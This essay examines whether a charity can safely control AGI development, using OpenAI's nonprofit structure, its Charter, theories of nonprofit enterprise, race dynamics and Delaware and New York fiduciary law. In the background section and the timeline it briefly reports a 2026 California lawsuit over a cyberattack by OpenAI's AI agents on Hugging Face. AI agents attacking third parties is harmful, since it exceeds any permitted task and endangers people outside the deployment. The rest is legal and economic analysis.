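# Can a public-benefit nonprofit safely control the development of AGI, and what would a fiduciary duty to humanity require?

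## What would it mean for a charity to control the development of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though exact definitions vary. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One proposal is to give the final say over the technology to a charity, an organisation with a public purpose and no owners. Investors could still fund the work and earn a return, but only the charity's directors could decide when to release a system or whether to halt its development. The law would require them to take the public purpose into account.

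OpenAI is the main test of the idea, because a nonprofit has had legal control of it since 2015. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended that control. The following April, a group of legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed the plan in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. *Not for Private Gain* (2025) defended a structure that could "harness market forces" without letting them overwhelm the charitable purpose. In May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Much of the dispute depended on terms from charity and company law.

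### Nonprofits, their directors and their supervisors

A nonprofit may charge for its services, pay salaries and end the year with a surplus, but it has no owners to receive that surplus. For example, under OpenAI's certificate of incorporation of December 8, 2015, which is attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's attorney general, the corporation has no stock and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. None of its income or assets may go to the private benefit of a director, an officer or anyone else. If it closes, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to a government for public use. In return for restrictions like these, section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts charities from federal income tax.

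Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company. Under OpenAI's first bylaws, the sitting directors elected the board each year and could remove a fellow director with or without cause. The board could have between one and seven seats. Nobody outside the board could vote on its members. This is common among charities and explains why critics complain that a charity's board answers to no one.

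The law does bind those directors through fiduciary duties, which require them to act for someone else or for a stated purpose rather than for themselves. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and to decide with reasonable attention. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the charity's interests ahead of their own. The duty of obedience requires them to stay faithful to the charity's stated purpose, so the board of a cancer charity cannot spend its money on an opera house. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes the duties of OpenAI's directors as owed to the nonprofit itself, in light of its charitable purposes.

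A charity has no shareholders who might sue a careless board. In the United States, each state's chief legal officer, the attorney general, supervises charities on the public's behalf instead. The two that matter for OpenAI are Delaware's, because OpenAI incorporated there, and California's, because it works and holds its assets there. California requires a charity to register within thirty days of first receiving assets. OpenAI gave that date as January 7, 2016, and the attorney general's office stamped its form on August 28, 2017, so this supervision depends a good deal on what charities send in and when.

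Oversight by the attorney general can become much more active. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office described a year and a half of investigation and negotiation over OpenAI's restructuring. The office also doesn't have to rely on charity law. In November 2026, it sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents, using statutes on unfair competition and nuisance, as the caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* shows.

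### How a charity can own a business

Charities may own businesses, and often set up a for-profit subsidiary because it can take investors' money and the charity cannot. The tax authorities then ask whether the business still serves the charity's purpose. Aprill and colleagues explain the rule with a 2004 ruling about a university that formed a venture with a video-training company to train teachers. Each side owned half and chose three of the six directors. The university kept the exclusive right to approve the curriculum, training materials, instructors and standard for passing the course, and the tax authorities concluded that the venture did not endanger the university's tax exemption. A federal appeals court also emphasized control in a case about St. David's, a hospital charity that had put all its hospitals into a partnership with a for-profit company. The court wrote that if a nonprofit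 enters a partnership and keeps control, it will presume that the partnership mainly serves the charitable purpose.

People use the word "control" for several powers. One is the power to choose who directs the business. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the nonprofit alone would appoint the directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. They described a second power, the right to veto certain acts, including a sale of the business or a change to its mission. Such a veto covers only the listed acts, so it could not stop a dangerous product launch unless launches were on the list.

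The charity might also own the technology. *Not for Private Gain* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling Congress in May 2023 that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". According to the letter, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a major investor, gave Microsoft no right to those technologies. Owning the system is a stronger position than appointing directors, because the charity can refuse to hand the system over. If it can only appoint directors, it has to work through them and may learn of a decision after they have made it.

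None of these powers requires a majority of the shares. Aprill and colleagues calculated from OpenAI's tax filings that the nonprofit owned 50 percent or less of the business at a time when it controlled the whole enterprise. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent when the restructuring closed in October 2025. It still appoints every director of the business. Control is also separate from grantmaking. The foundation runs grant programmes in the life sciences, AI resilience and civil society, and it could run all of them without any say over how OpenAI builds its models.

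Formal control, the legal right to decide, differs from real control, the practical ability to make a decision hold. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its formal control to dismiss Altman as CEO in November 2023, but he was back within days.

### Two meanings of "public benefit corporation"

In Delaware, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that has shareholders and can pay them dividends. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the statute, which requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. California uses almost the same term for a kind of charity. On the form OpenAI's nonprofit used to register there, "charitable (public benefit) corporation" refers to an organisation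 with no shareholders.

OpenAI now has both a charity, the Foundation, and a PBC under Delaware law, OpenAI Group, which has run the business since October 2025. OpenAI Group's directors have to weigh investors' returns against the mission, but the memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI makes an exception for safety and security, where they may consider only the mission. PBC status alone guarantees little. In the May 2025 response, OpenAI's own lawyers described Elon Musk's rival company xAI as a PBC without a charitable mission.

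### OpenAI's first design, 2015 to 2019

In its founding announcement of December 11, 2015, OpenAI (2015) presented itself as a nonprofit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" for humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Under its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI would fund research, development and distribution of AI technology, which would benefit the public, and would seek to open-source it "when applicable". Neither AGI nor safety appears in the certificate's statement of purpose. The mission that people now quote, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, dates from 2018, and OpenAI added it to its articles of incorporation in 2020.

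Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's tax filings year by year and found that its goal of advancing digital intelligence had become, by 2021, a mission to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity". These differences in wording matter because the duty of obedience binds a board to the charity's stated purpose, and a board whose task is to build AGI may act differently from one whose task is to see that AGI turns out well. *Not for Private Gain* quotes Greg Brockman, a co-founder and OpenAI's president, as saying that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI".

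OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a one-page statement of principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an economic test that doesn't depend on how the systems think. OpenAI said it would try to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve a good outcome. The section on broadly distributed benefits includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI added that it expected to need substantial resources and would work to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. Because the Charter is a policy document, its statement of fiduciary duty probably did not by itself create a duty that a court would enforce.

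The Charter's most concrete promise is its stop-and-assist commitment. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would turn into a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the terms to case-by-case agreements and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a trigger.

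The Charter doesn't say who would judge whether a rival is value-aligned or estimate its chances of success, and it describes the trigger only as "typical". The promise is also in tension with another of the Charter's principles, that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence. To keep the promise, the board would have to tell staff and investors to give up the race just when winning looked most valuable. It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles that, according to Euronews (2026), put less weight on AGI. An unsigned blog post, ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, reports that they omit the promise. However, the 2018 Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026.

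By 2019 OpenAI had decided that donations, which totaled $130.5 million, could not pay for the computing power it needed. On March 11 of that year it announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). In a limited partnership (LP), a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners mostly supply money. The nonprofit owned the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

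According to OpenAI's tax filing for 2020, the nonprofit's contribution included a licence to its technology, which independent appraisers valued. In exchange, the nonprofit received a capped stake and the right to everything left over once the other partners had reached their caps. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected the cap to be lower in later rounds.

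The rules also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, such as decisions about payouts. In March 2019, three of the eight directors were employees of the new subsidiary.

Investors and employees had to sign an agreement that opened with a warning. It put the general partner's duty to the mission and the principles of the Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The partnership might never make a profit, and the general partner could put all the cash back into research. The cover sheet advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Four years later, OpenAI was still using nearly the same notice on the front page of the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability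 Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an agreement for holders of interests in the business. The Charter thus gained some legal weight that it had lacked as a web page, because the people with the most to lose from its principles had accepted them in a contract.

OpenAI also had tax reasons for this care. In its 2021 tax return, it stated that the partnership had to give charitable purposes priority over maximising profits, could not endanger the nonprofit's tax exemption, and had to deal with the nonprofit at arm's length or on better terms. Aprill and colleagues think the structure went further than tax law required, but would be worth nothing if the directors neglected their duties. The 2019 agreements left the board free to put the mission before profit, and an investor who had signed one would have had trouble objecting. Whether the board would use that freedom depended on who sat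 on it and how much pressure they could withstand.

### Main events, 2015 to 2026

- **December 2015:** OpenAI's founders incorporate it as a Delaware nonprofit and announce it to the public.
- **2018:** OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- **March 11, 2019:** OpenAI announces its capped-profit subsidiary, under the control of the nonprofit's board.
- **November 2023:** The nonprofit's board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns within days.
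- **October 28, 2025:** OpenAI announces its new structure, after agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.
- **June 2026:** OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, reports Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.
- **November 16, 2026:** California sues OpenAI over its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, the subject of the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).
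- **December 1, 2026:** The New York Times ranks the Foundation as the largest US charity, in a report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

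## Why might a charity be a safer controller than investors?

The economic case for charity control begins with ordinary services whose quality buyers can't easily judge. Parents who pay a nursery in advance can't watch the teachers all day, and a patient who reaches a hospital in an emergency has no time to compare surgeons. In both cases the seller can take the money and then skimp on the service, and the buyer may never find out.

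### Contract failure

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this problem contract failure and built a theory on it. If the people who run a nursery can't take its profits for themselves, they have less to gain from hiring worse teachers, and parents who know this have a reason to trust them. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), Hwang and Lund call this the leading economic theory of nonprofit business, though they don't think it is enough by itself.

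AI developers also sell a product that buyers can only partly judge. A customer can see whether a chatbot's answer reads well, but not how many safety tests the developer ran before release or which bad results its managers accepted. With AGI, buyers could probably judge even less, since some failures might show up only after millions of people were using the system.

Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that contract failure helps explain why donors want nonprofits but confuses the analysis of nonprofits that exist to serve their customers. Donors, including OpenAI's early ones, pay for something that goes to other people, so they can't easily check on it. Hwang and Lund add that nonprofits control the brewer Carlsberg and the candymaker Hershey, whose products anyone can judge by tasting them. Customer ignorance therefore doesn't explain why those arrangements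 last.

### Weak incentives and hidden quality

In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned Hansmann's idea into a small mathematical model. A founder first decides whether her firm will be a nonprofit. She then sells one unit of a product and chooses its quality only after she has been paid. No court can verify the quality, so the buyer can't sue over it.

The founder of a for-profit firm keeps every dollar she saves by cutting quality. The founder of a nonprofit can enjoy the savings only as perks, such as a better office or longer holidays, which are worth less to her than cash. In either case, shoddy work hurts her reputation or her conscience.

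Suppose, with invented figures, that an entrepreneur can save $100 by using cheaper materials, but would pay $70 to avoid doing shoddy work. If she owns a for-profit firm, she keeps the full $100, so she cuts the quality. If she heads a nonprofit, she can take the savings only as perks, which she values at 50 cents on the dollar. The savings are then worth only $50 to her, so she doesn't cut the quality.

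In Glaeser and Shleifer's notation, the for-profit founder raises quality until the cost of a further small improvement, c′(q), equals b, her personal loss from falling short by that amount. The nonprofit founder continues until c′(q) = b/d, where d is the value to her of a dollar of perks. Since d is less than 1 and each improvement costs more than the last, the nonprofit ends up with higher quality. This holds even if the founder is entirely selfish, but if shoddy work harms neither her reputation nor her conscience, b is zero and she will choose the same low quality under either form.

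Founders may accept this handicap because buyers will pay more for quality they can trust. Glaeser and Shleifer expect nonprofits where sellers have many chances to cut quality after the sale, customers or workers find it hard to leave, founders are public-spirited, and the activity depends on donations or is not too profitable. OpenAI in 2015 fits this description fairly well. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), the nonprofit-law expert Rose Chan Loui retells a story about OpenAI's early recruiting, in which Greg Brockman offered ten AI researchers much less than Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted.

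The nonprofit form has become a worse fit for AGI companies as their expected profits have grown. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, because the people who run a nonprofit can enjoy its profits only as perks, such as nicer offices, and perks are a poor substitute for billions of dollars. They also point out that a commitment to nonprofit status has value only if the founder can't convert the firm later and pocket the profits. A nonprofit on the verge of AGI would therefore have the most to gain from converting just when the public most needed it to remain a nonprofit. Its original commitment gives the public little protection if the law lets it convert easily.

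Glaeser and Shleifer find that donations raise a nonprofit's quality. Perquisites bring less pleasure the more of them one has, so donations make the next dollar less tempting to the people running it. An AI developer that has to find billions for computing power is in the opposite position, because every dollar of revenue matters to it.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, raises a more basic objection. Nonprofit managers also have a reason to provide poor quality, because it saves effort as well as money. On this account, both nonprofits and for-profit firms will cheat, and the market price will fall until only the worst quality is on offer. The nonprofit label is not a reliable signal either, because untrustworthy and inefficient providers can adopt it at even lower cost than good ones.

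The objection also applies to AI, where cutting corners often saves a developer time. If its managers skip a month of safety tests, they release a month earlier. A ban on distributing profit reduces the money they gain from releasing early, but not the fame or influence they would get from being first. It is therefore a poor restraint on people who care more about building AGI than about getting rich.

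Glaeser and Shleifer also mention substitutes for nonprofit ownership, namely reputation, competition and certification, and discuss why diamond sellers aren't nonprofits. Buyers can rely on certification by the Gemological Institute of America, which is itself a nonprofit. A similar arrangement for AI could have investors as the owners and a charity as the independent tester. But certification protects buyers by letting them refuse uncertified products, and the people harmed by an AI disaster may never have been buyers.

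### Harm that investors don't pay for

Contract failure concerns people who deal with the firm, so the case for protecting those bystanders needs a different argument. They pay no extra for a careful developer, so a founder gets no market reward for protecting them. She would have to choose the nonprofit form out of conviction, or a government would have to require it.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a new AI system. If the release goes well, the company earns $50 billion. If it ends in disaster, the company loses its entire value and the world suffers $100 trillion of damage. The shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, and no court can collect $100 trillion from a company that has $1 trillion.

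The release pays on average as long as the chance of disaster is below the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. For investors that is 50/(50 + 1,000), or about 4.8 percent. The limit changes a great deal with what the decision-maker counts:

| What the decision-maker counts | Gain if all goes well | Loss in a disaster | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' money only | $50 billion | $1 trillion | about 4.8% |
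| All harm, but no benefit beyond the profit | $50 billion | $100 trillion | about 0.05% |
| All harm, and a public gain of ten times the profit | $500 billion | $100 trillion | about 0.5% |
| All harm, and a public gain of a hundred times the profit | $5 trillion | $100 trillion | about 4.8% |

If releasing a system carries a 1 percent chance of disaster and the public gain is ten times the profit, investors can expect to make $39.5 billion on average, so they release it. The public can expect to lose $505 billion. This can happen without anyone in the company being wicked or misinformed, because the investors have calculated correctly for the money they have at stake.

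A charity's directors could do the wider calculation, which counts the harm to everyone else, because their duty is to a public purpose. The charity is a safer controller only if they do. A charity with a 26 percent stake, like the OpenAI Foundation's in October 2025, receives 26 percent of the gain and bears 26 percent of the loss, so if its directors looked only at the value of that stake, their limit would be the same 4.8 percent.

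That duty must also apply to whoever makes the decision. In *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) warned that Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation choose profit over purpose, even when a nonprofit has appointed them. They wrote in June 2025, before OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general partly addressed this problem with an exception for safety and security.

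The example probably makes investors look more reckless than they are. Many of them own shares in hundreds of other companies, which a $100 trillion disaster would also damage, and they would live through it like everyone else. This should bring their limit below 4.8 percent, but not as low as the public's, because each investor still bears only a small part of the total harm.

In the last row of the table, the public gains a hundred times the profit, but its limit is the same as the investors' because the harm to the world is also a hundred times the harm to the company. If the public stood to gain even more, investors would be too cautious. So the argument for a charity holds only if investors ignore a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. This could easily be false for a drug that cures millions of people and can injure a few.

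Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, raised the point that if AGI will cure all diseases, reaching it a month sooner saves millions of lives. He and Chan Loui agreed that such speed isn't the charity's mission, which Zingales took to be developing safe AI. But OpenAI's stated purpose is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, which seems to include people who would die waiting. A better reason for caution is that a board can usually reverse a delay but may be unable to reverse a disaster. Because no board can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster to a tenth of a percent, a great deal would depend on whether the directors wanted proof of safety before a release or proof of danger before a halt.

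Zingales also noted that the first investors could already earn up to 100 times their money under the nonprofit's control, yet OpenAI claimed that the structure made it hard to raise more. He argued that the charity's control can cost investors money only where the profitable choice is bad for humanity, which is exactly where investors shouldn't be in charge. This is a good point, but it proves less than he thinks, because investors might also want to get rid of a board that is slow or badly informed, or that has odd priorities of its own. Such a board can cost them money without making anybody safer.

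### What directors and staff may want instead

Shareholders have a selfish reason to monitor managers, because overpaying a chief executive leaves less money for them. A nonprofit has no owners with this incentive. State attorneys general are supposed to fill the gap, but Hwang and Lund note that they generally lack the resources and incentives to watch nonprofits closely. Economists call the resulting waste and self-dealing "agency costs." Familiar examples are high salaries and expansion for its own sake.

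The problem could be more dangerous in an AI developer. Directors may want the prestige of overseeing the organisation that built AGI, or the power that came with it. They would also have a respectable reason to grow, since OpenAI's Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to have influence. Having no shareholders would not change these motives. In the example above, a director who cared enough about being first might accept a higher chance of disaster than an investor would.

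Hwang and Lund argue that a sincere purpose can serve some of the functions that shareholders serve in other organisations. It gives managers a direction, motivates staff, and gives outsiders a standard to hold the organisation to. People are more likely to believe in the purpose when the organisation gives up profit for it, which gives a nonprofit an advantage. The nine researchers who took lower pay illustrate this motivation, although Chan Loui was relaying an anecdote, not reporting a study.

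The evidence for this answer is mostly that many nonprofit businesses survive and do well. This counts against the prediction that an organisation without shareholders will become wasteful. It is much weaker evidence about whether directors would turn down a very profitable product because it was dangerous, since the board of a company that sells beer or furniture rarely faces that choice.

A nonprofit can also end up serving its own staff. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, looked at hospitals, museums, universities and the church and found significant signs of capture by elite workers in all of them. These institutions still did their basic jobs reasonably well, which he thought was probably because they had to compete.

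The elite workers in AI are the researchers, and OpenAI has given its employees equity since 2019. *Not for Private Gain* quotes a 2025 court filing in which OpenAI complained that its structure made it harder to attract and keep skilled people, because its competitors could offer conventional equity to employees "who want a stake in the enterprise they're helping to build". Employees with a stake gain from a successful release much as investors do. They can also threaten to leave, as most OpenAI employees did after the board dismissed Altman.

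Competition is also a worse remedy here than in Glaeser's examples. A hospital that has to compete for patients can't let its senior doctors run it purely for their own comfort, but an AI developer under the same pressure has a reason to shorten its safety tests.

Some of this can be fixed. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest filling a nonprofit's board with people who don't value its perks, ideally donors. OpenAI took a step in this direction in 2019 by allowing only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake, but such a rule can't screen out directors who want power.

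### Can one careful developer slow a race?

Even a perfectly careful charity controls only its own company, and others may still develop AGI. This worry predates OpenAI. In a May 2015 email reproduced in *Not for Private Gain*, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a nonprofit as a way to enter the race.

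Bethany McLean, Zingales's co-host, objected that if OpenAI shut down because it couldn't fulfil its purpose, others would carry on and its disappearance "would be a blip". A developer that holds back may lose its customers, its best researchers and its influence over how the technology develops, and somebody less careful may build AGI instead.

The race objection works well if one company's release replaces another's, but badly if it adds to it. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a charity's system has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and a rival's has a 2 percent chance. If only the first AGI matters, because whoever builds it shapes everything afterwards, the charity raises the risk from 1 percent to 2 percent by holding back. If the rival would release its system either way and each system is a separate danger, holding back lowers the risk from about 3 percent to 2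 percent.

McLean herself questioned whether it matters who gets there first if a rival can copy the leader moments later. As she understood it, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had got where it was largely by building on OpenAI's work. But easy copying also makes restraint less effective, since a leader who paused would have only a short time before others caught up.

*Not for Private Gain* replies that a charity can help a rival instead of competing with it. If OpenAI believed that an American company had to reach AGI before a Chinese one, it could offer its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American company or to the US government. Chan Loui suggested that a fully independent nonprofit might decide that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic was doing a better job and give its resources to that company. Both proposals follow from the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment,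 but they require a rival that deserves the help, and neither comes with an example of a leading company that gave up a race in this way.

They also point out that the race argument justifies speed only if the world would be better off with AGI from OpenAI than from whoever would otherwise build it. Here they do offer evidence, including reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date, and its failure to give a safety team the 20 percent of its computing power it had promised. This is reasonable evidence against trusting OpenAI to win the race. But it is also a problem for their own case, because the nonprofit legally controlled OpenAI the whole time.

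Another reply is that restraint by a leading developer makes it easier for all of them to slow down. Whether it does depends on what the rivals want. In an assurance game, each would prefer to slow down if the others did too, so they race out of fear, and one company can reduce that fear by slowing down first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the others did, so a company that slows down just gives up its lead.

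A charity might have an advantage in the first situation. Rivals could suspect that an investor-owned company had paused for marketing or to hide technical trouble, whereas a charity's duty to the public gives it a clear reason to pause sincerely. Its pause would also show lawmakers that pausing is possible, and the charity would then have a commercial interest in rules that held its competitors to the same standard. This argument is based on incentives, and supporting it would require cases in which competitors held back at least partly because they saw a leader do so.

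The reply also depends on the charity being a leading developer. Competitors have little reason to respond when a company far behind them slows down. To influence them by slowing down, a charity therefore has to stay near the front, which takes more money than OpenAI could raise from donors.

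## To whom is a duty to humanity owed, and does the law recognise it?

The argument for charity control depends on directors being required to act for the public even when this costs their organisation money. In its Charter, OpenAI identifies that public as humanity, to whom it says it owes its "primary fiduciary duty". In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Latsonas (2026) finds it hard to see how such a broad duty could "constrain, discipline, or bind at all".

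He compares it with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case about two men who leased and developed a property together. As the lease was ending, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable deal, which he accepted without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon should have disclosed the offer and let Meinhard share in it. Salmon owed his strict duty to one man, who knew what he had lost and could sue for it, whereas humanity can't sue anyone. Charity law has nevertheless worked for centuries with beneficiaries nobody could list, by treating the duty as owed to a purpose.

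### Duties to a purpose

A private trust, such as one a parent sets up for her children, generally needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify, because someone has to be able to enforce it. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), an English court refused to uphold a gift for "objects of benevolence and liberality". Those words covered more than charity, and no identifiable person could complain if the bishop misspent the money.

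A charity has to benefit the public or a large enough part of it, so a fund for three named orphans is not charitable, but a fund for the orphans of a city can be. Directors therefore owe their duties "to the charity's purposes rather than to a specific person or persons", according to the American Law Institute's 2021 restatement of charity law, as quoted in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law*. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

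So the size of the public is not a legal obstacle. A charity looking for a malaria vaccine already works for people in dozens of countries, including people who haven't been born yet. "Humanity" in OpenAI's mission can likewise describe who should benefit without giving any individual a personal claim. Someone who loses their job to an OpenAI product can't sue the Foundation's directors for breaching a duty to them as a member of humanity. Enforcing the purpose falls mainly to the attorneys general.

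A duty to a purpose can also require directors to give up their own organisation. According to the restatement, a charity may sometimes serve its purposes best by closing and transferring its assets to another charity with similar purposes. So a board that kept OpenAI's stop-and-assist commitment would not necessarily be betraying the nonprofit. But the restatement describes a transfer to another charity, and Anthropic, the rival that Rose Chan Loui suggested OpenAI's nonprofit might help, is a for-profit company. A board would need much better safeguards before giving charitable assets to a business with shareholders.

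### Delaware's rule for charity directors

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) is an important ruling on the duties of such a nonprofit's directors. The case concerned the F.M. Kirby Foundation, which a retail magnate set up in 1931. Its certificate of incorporation required at least three members, who elected the directors, but the founder's grandson Fred was the only member for eleven years. He then secretly made his wife and four children members, and in 1986 they voted his three siblings off the board. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined the case on behalf of the public.

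The court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose owe it a "special duty" to further that purpose and look after its property. They exceed the charity's legal powers if they put its property at risk or create a "palpable and identifiable threat" to its goals. The court also wrote that judges can't second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions that are valid on their face, just as they can't second-guess the business judgement of a company's directors.

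Fred won. He had violated the certificate by leaving the seats empty, but he had since filled them, and nobody had shown that his scheming harmed the foundation. Its assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under his direction. The court agreed that he might have shown "a lack of brotherly regard", but he owed his duties as a member and director to the foundation, not to his siblings.

The attorney general also challenged a 1985 share swap between the foundation and Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired and in which all four of the foundation's directors held large blocks of stock. He wanted the court to apply trust law, which nearly bans such self-dealing, but the court applied the more flexible rules of corporate law. It required the directors to prove that the deal was entirely fair to the foundation, and concluded that it was.

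The Kirby Foundation existed for "religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes". This is hardly narrower than benefiting humanity, yet the court still counted it as a limited purpose that directors had a special duty to advance. Directors therefore still have the duty when the purpose is broad, but it is easier to satisfy, because almost any sensible grant would serve one of those ends.

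The test of a "palpable and identifiable threat" is also hard to apply to AGI. If the Foundation's directors gave away their power over OpenAI's business for nothing, a judge could easily identify the threat to the mission. That would be harder if they released a model with a small chance of causing disaster that nobody could measure. Directors who had commissioned tests, read the results and written down their reasons would probably get the same deference that Fred did.

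### Is obedience a separate duty?

The "special duty" in *Oberly* closely resembles the duty of obedience, which a New York court applied by name in 1999. Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital wanted to sell its assets and use the proceeds to pay for a new mission. According to LexPlug's study guide to the case, *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*, a charity that sells nearly everything it owns must show that the price is fair and that the sale promotes its purposes. Under this rule, it may drop its historic mission only as a carefully chosen last resort, and the value of its land is not a good enough reason. Healio's *Judge preserves MEETH's charitable mission* (2000) reported that the hospital had to consider all offers and choose the one that best reflected its historic mission.

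The New York court looked much harder at the directors' choice than the Delaware court had looked at Fred's. This is largely because a New York statute required the hospital to justify its sale to a judge in advance, whereas Fred's siblings had to attack decisions he had already made. Who must persuade the court probably matters more than what the duty is called. OpenAI's abandoned plan of December 2024 resembles the hospital sale. A charity that trades control of an AI developer for money to spend on grants may do a great deal of good, but its directors still have to explain why the trade serves the charity's original purpose.

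Scholars disagree about whether obedience should be a separate duty. Faul and Kumaran (2026), in *Unruly Boards*, call the duty impractical and largely redundant, and would abolish it while keeping obedience as a principle that underlies the other duties. *Obedience as the Foundation* likewise argues that obedience underlies care and loyalty, but it defends a "trinitarian" theory of three duties against the usual theory of two. It relies on trust law, where a founder's instructions can bind trustees long after the founder has died.

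The disagreement would matter if a careful, unselfish board departed from the charity's purpose. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit directors might decide, after a year of honest study, to leave AI altogether and spend everything on cancer research, with no financial gain to themselves. If loyalty only means not serving oneself, they would have breached only the duty of obedience. The restatement defines loyalty in terms of the charity's purposes, so under its definition they would also be disloyal. Faul and Kumaran's proposal would therefore change little under the restatement's definition, but under the narrower one it would remove the only duty that keeps an AGI charity working on AGI.

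### One release decision under three standards

Suppose a company's board is deciding whether to release a new AI model that it expects to make a $10 billion profit. After reading a careful safety report, the directors believe the model will do the public more harm than good, mainly by helping criminals attack people who never use it. They also expect that the release would be legal and that the company wouldn't have to pay for most of the harm.

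The directors of an ordinary company owe loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026) says they should aim for the corporation's long-term value for its stockholders. They may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. Such a board could hold back an AI model because it feared lawsuits, new regulation or a loss of customers, and a court would rarely question its judgement. But it could not properly hold the model back if it believed that doing so would make stockholders poorer even in the long run.

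A public benefit corporation (PBC) has to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of the people it affects and its public benefit, but section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* doesn't rank or weight them. Under the section's safe harbour, directors' decisions on this balance satisfy their duties to the corporation and its stockholders if they are informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the PBC's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in such a decision. Directors also owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. The interests of people the company's AI model is likely to harm therefore count in the balance, but don't give rise to a duty to those people.

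*Drakes Landing* is the first written decision on how this works when control of a PBC changes hands. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash in January 2025. Two of its lenders offered a rescue that would raise their combined holding from about 25 percent of the stock to nearly 85 percent. Investors who together owned more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of independent directors approved the deal without one.

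The *Revlon* rule requires directors who sell control of an ordinary company to seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors can't have this as their single goal, because the statute requires them to balance three interests, and he dismissed the suit. The stockholders had criticised only the search for a better deal, and had not alleged that the committee failed to inform itself about the other two interests. Cooley's note *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) points out that MPower won because of this omission, not because the record showed that the interests had been balanced. Cook left open whether courts might apply a stricter test of reasonableness to such deals in future.

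A charity reverses the ordinary company's rule by treating money as a means to its purpose. The $10 billion still matters, since it could pay for safety research or keep the charity's developer among the leaders in AGI development. The directors could approve the release if they reasonably believed that these benefits outweighed the harm, but they would have to refuse if they believed that the release would set back the mission even after counting everything the profit could buy.

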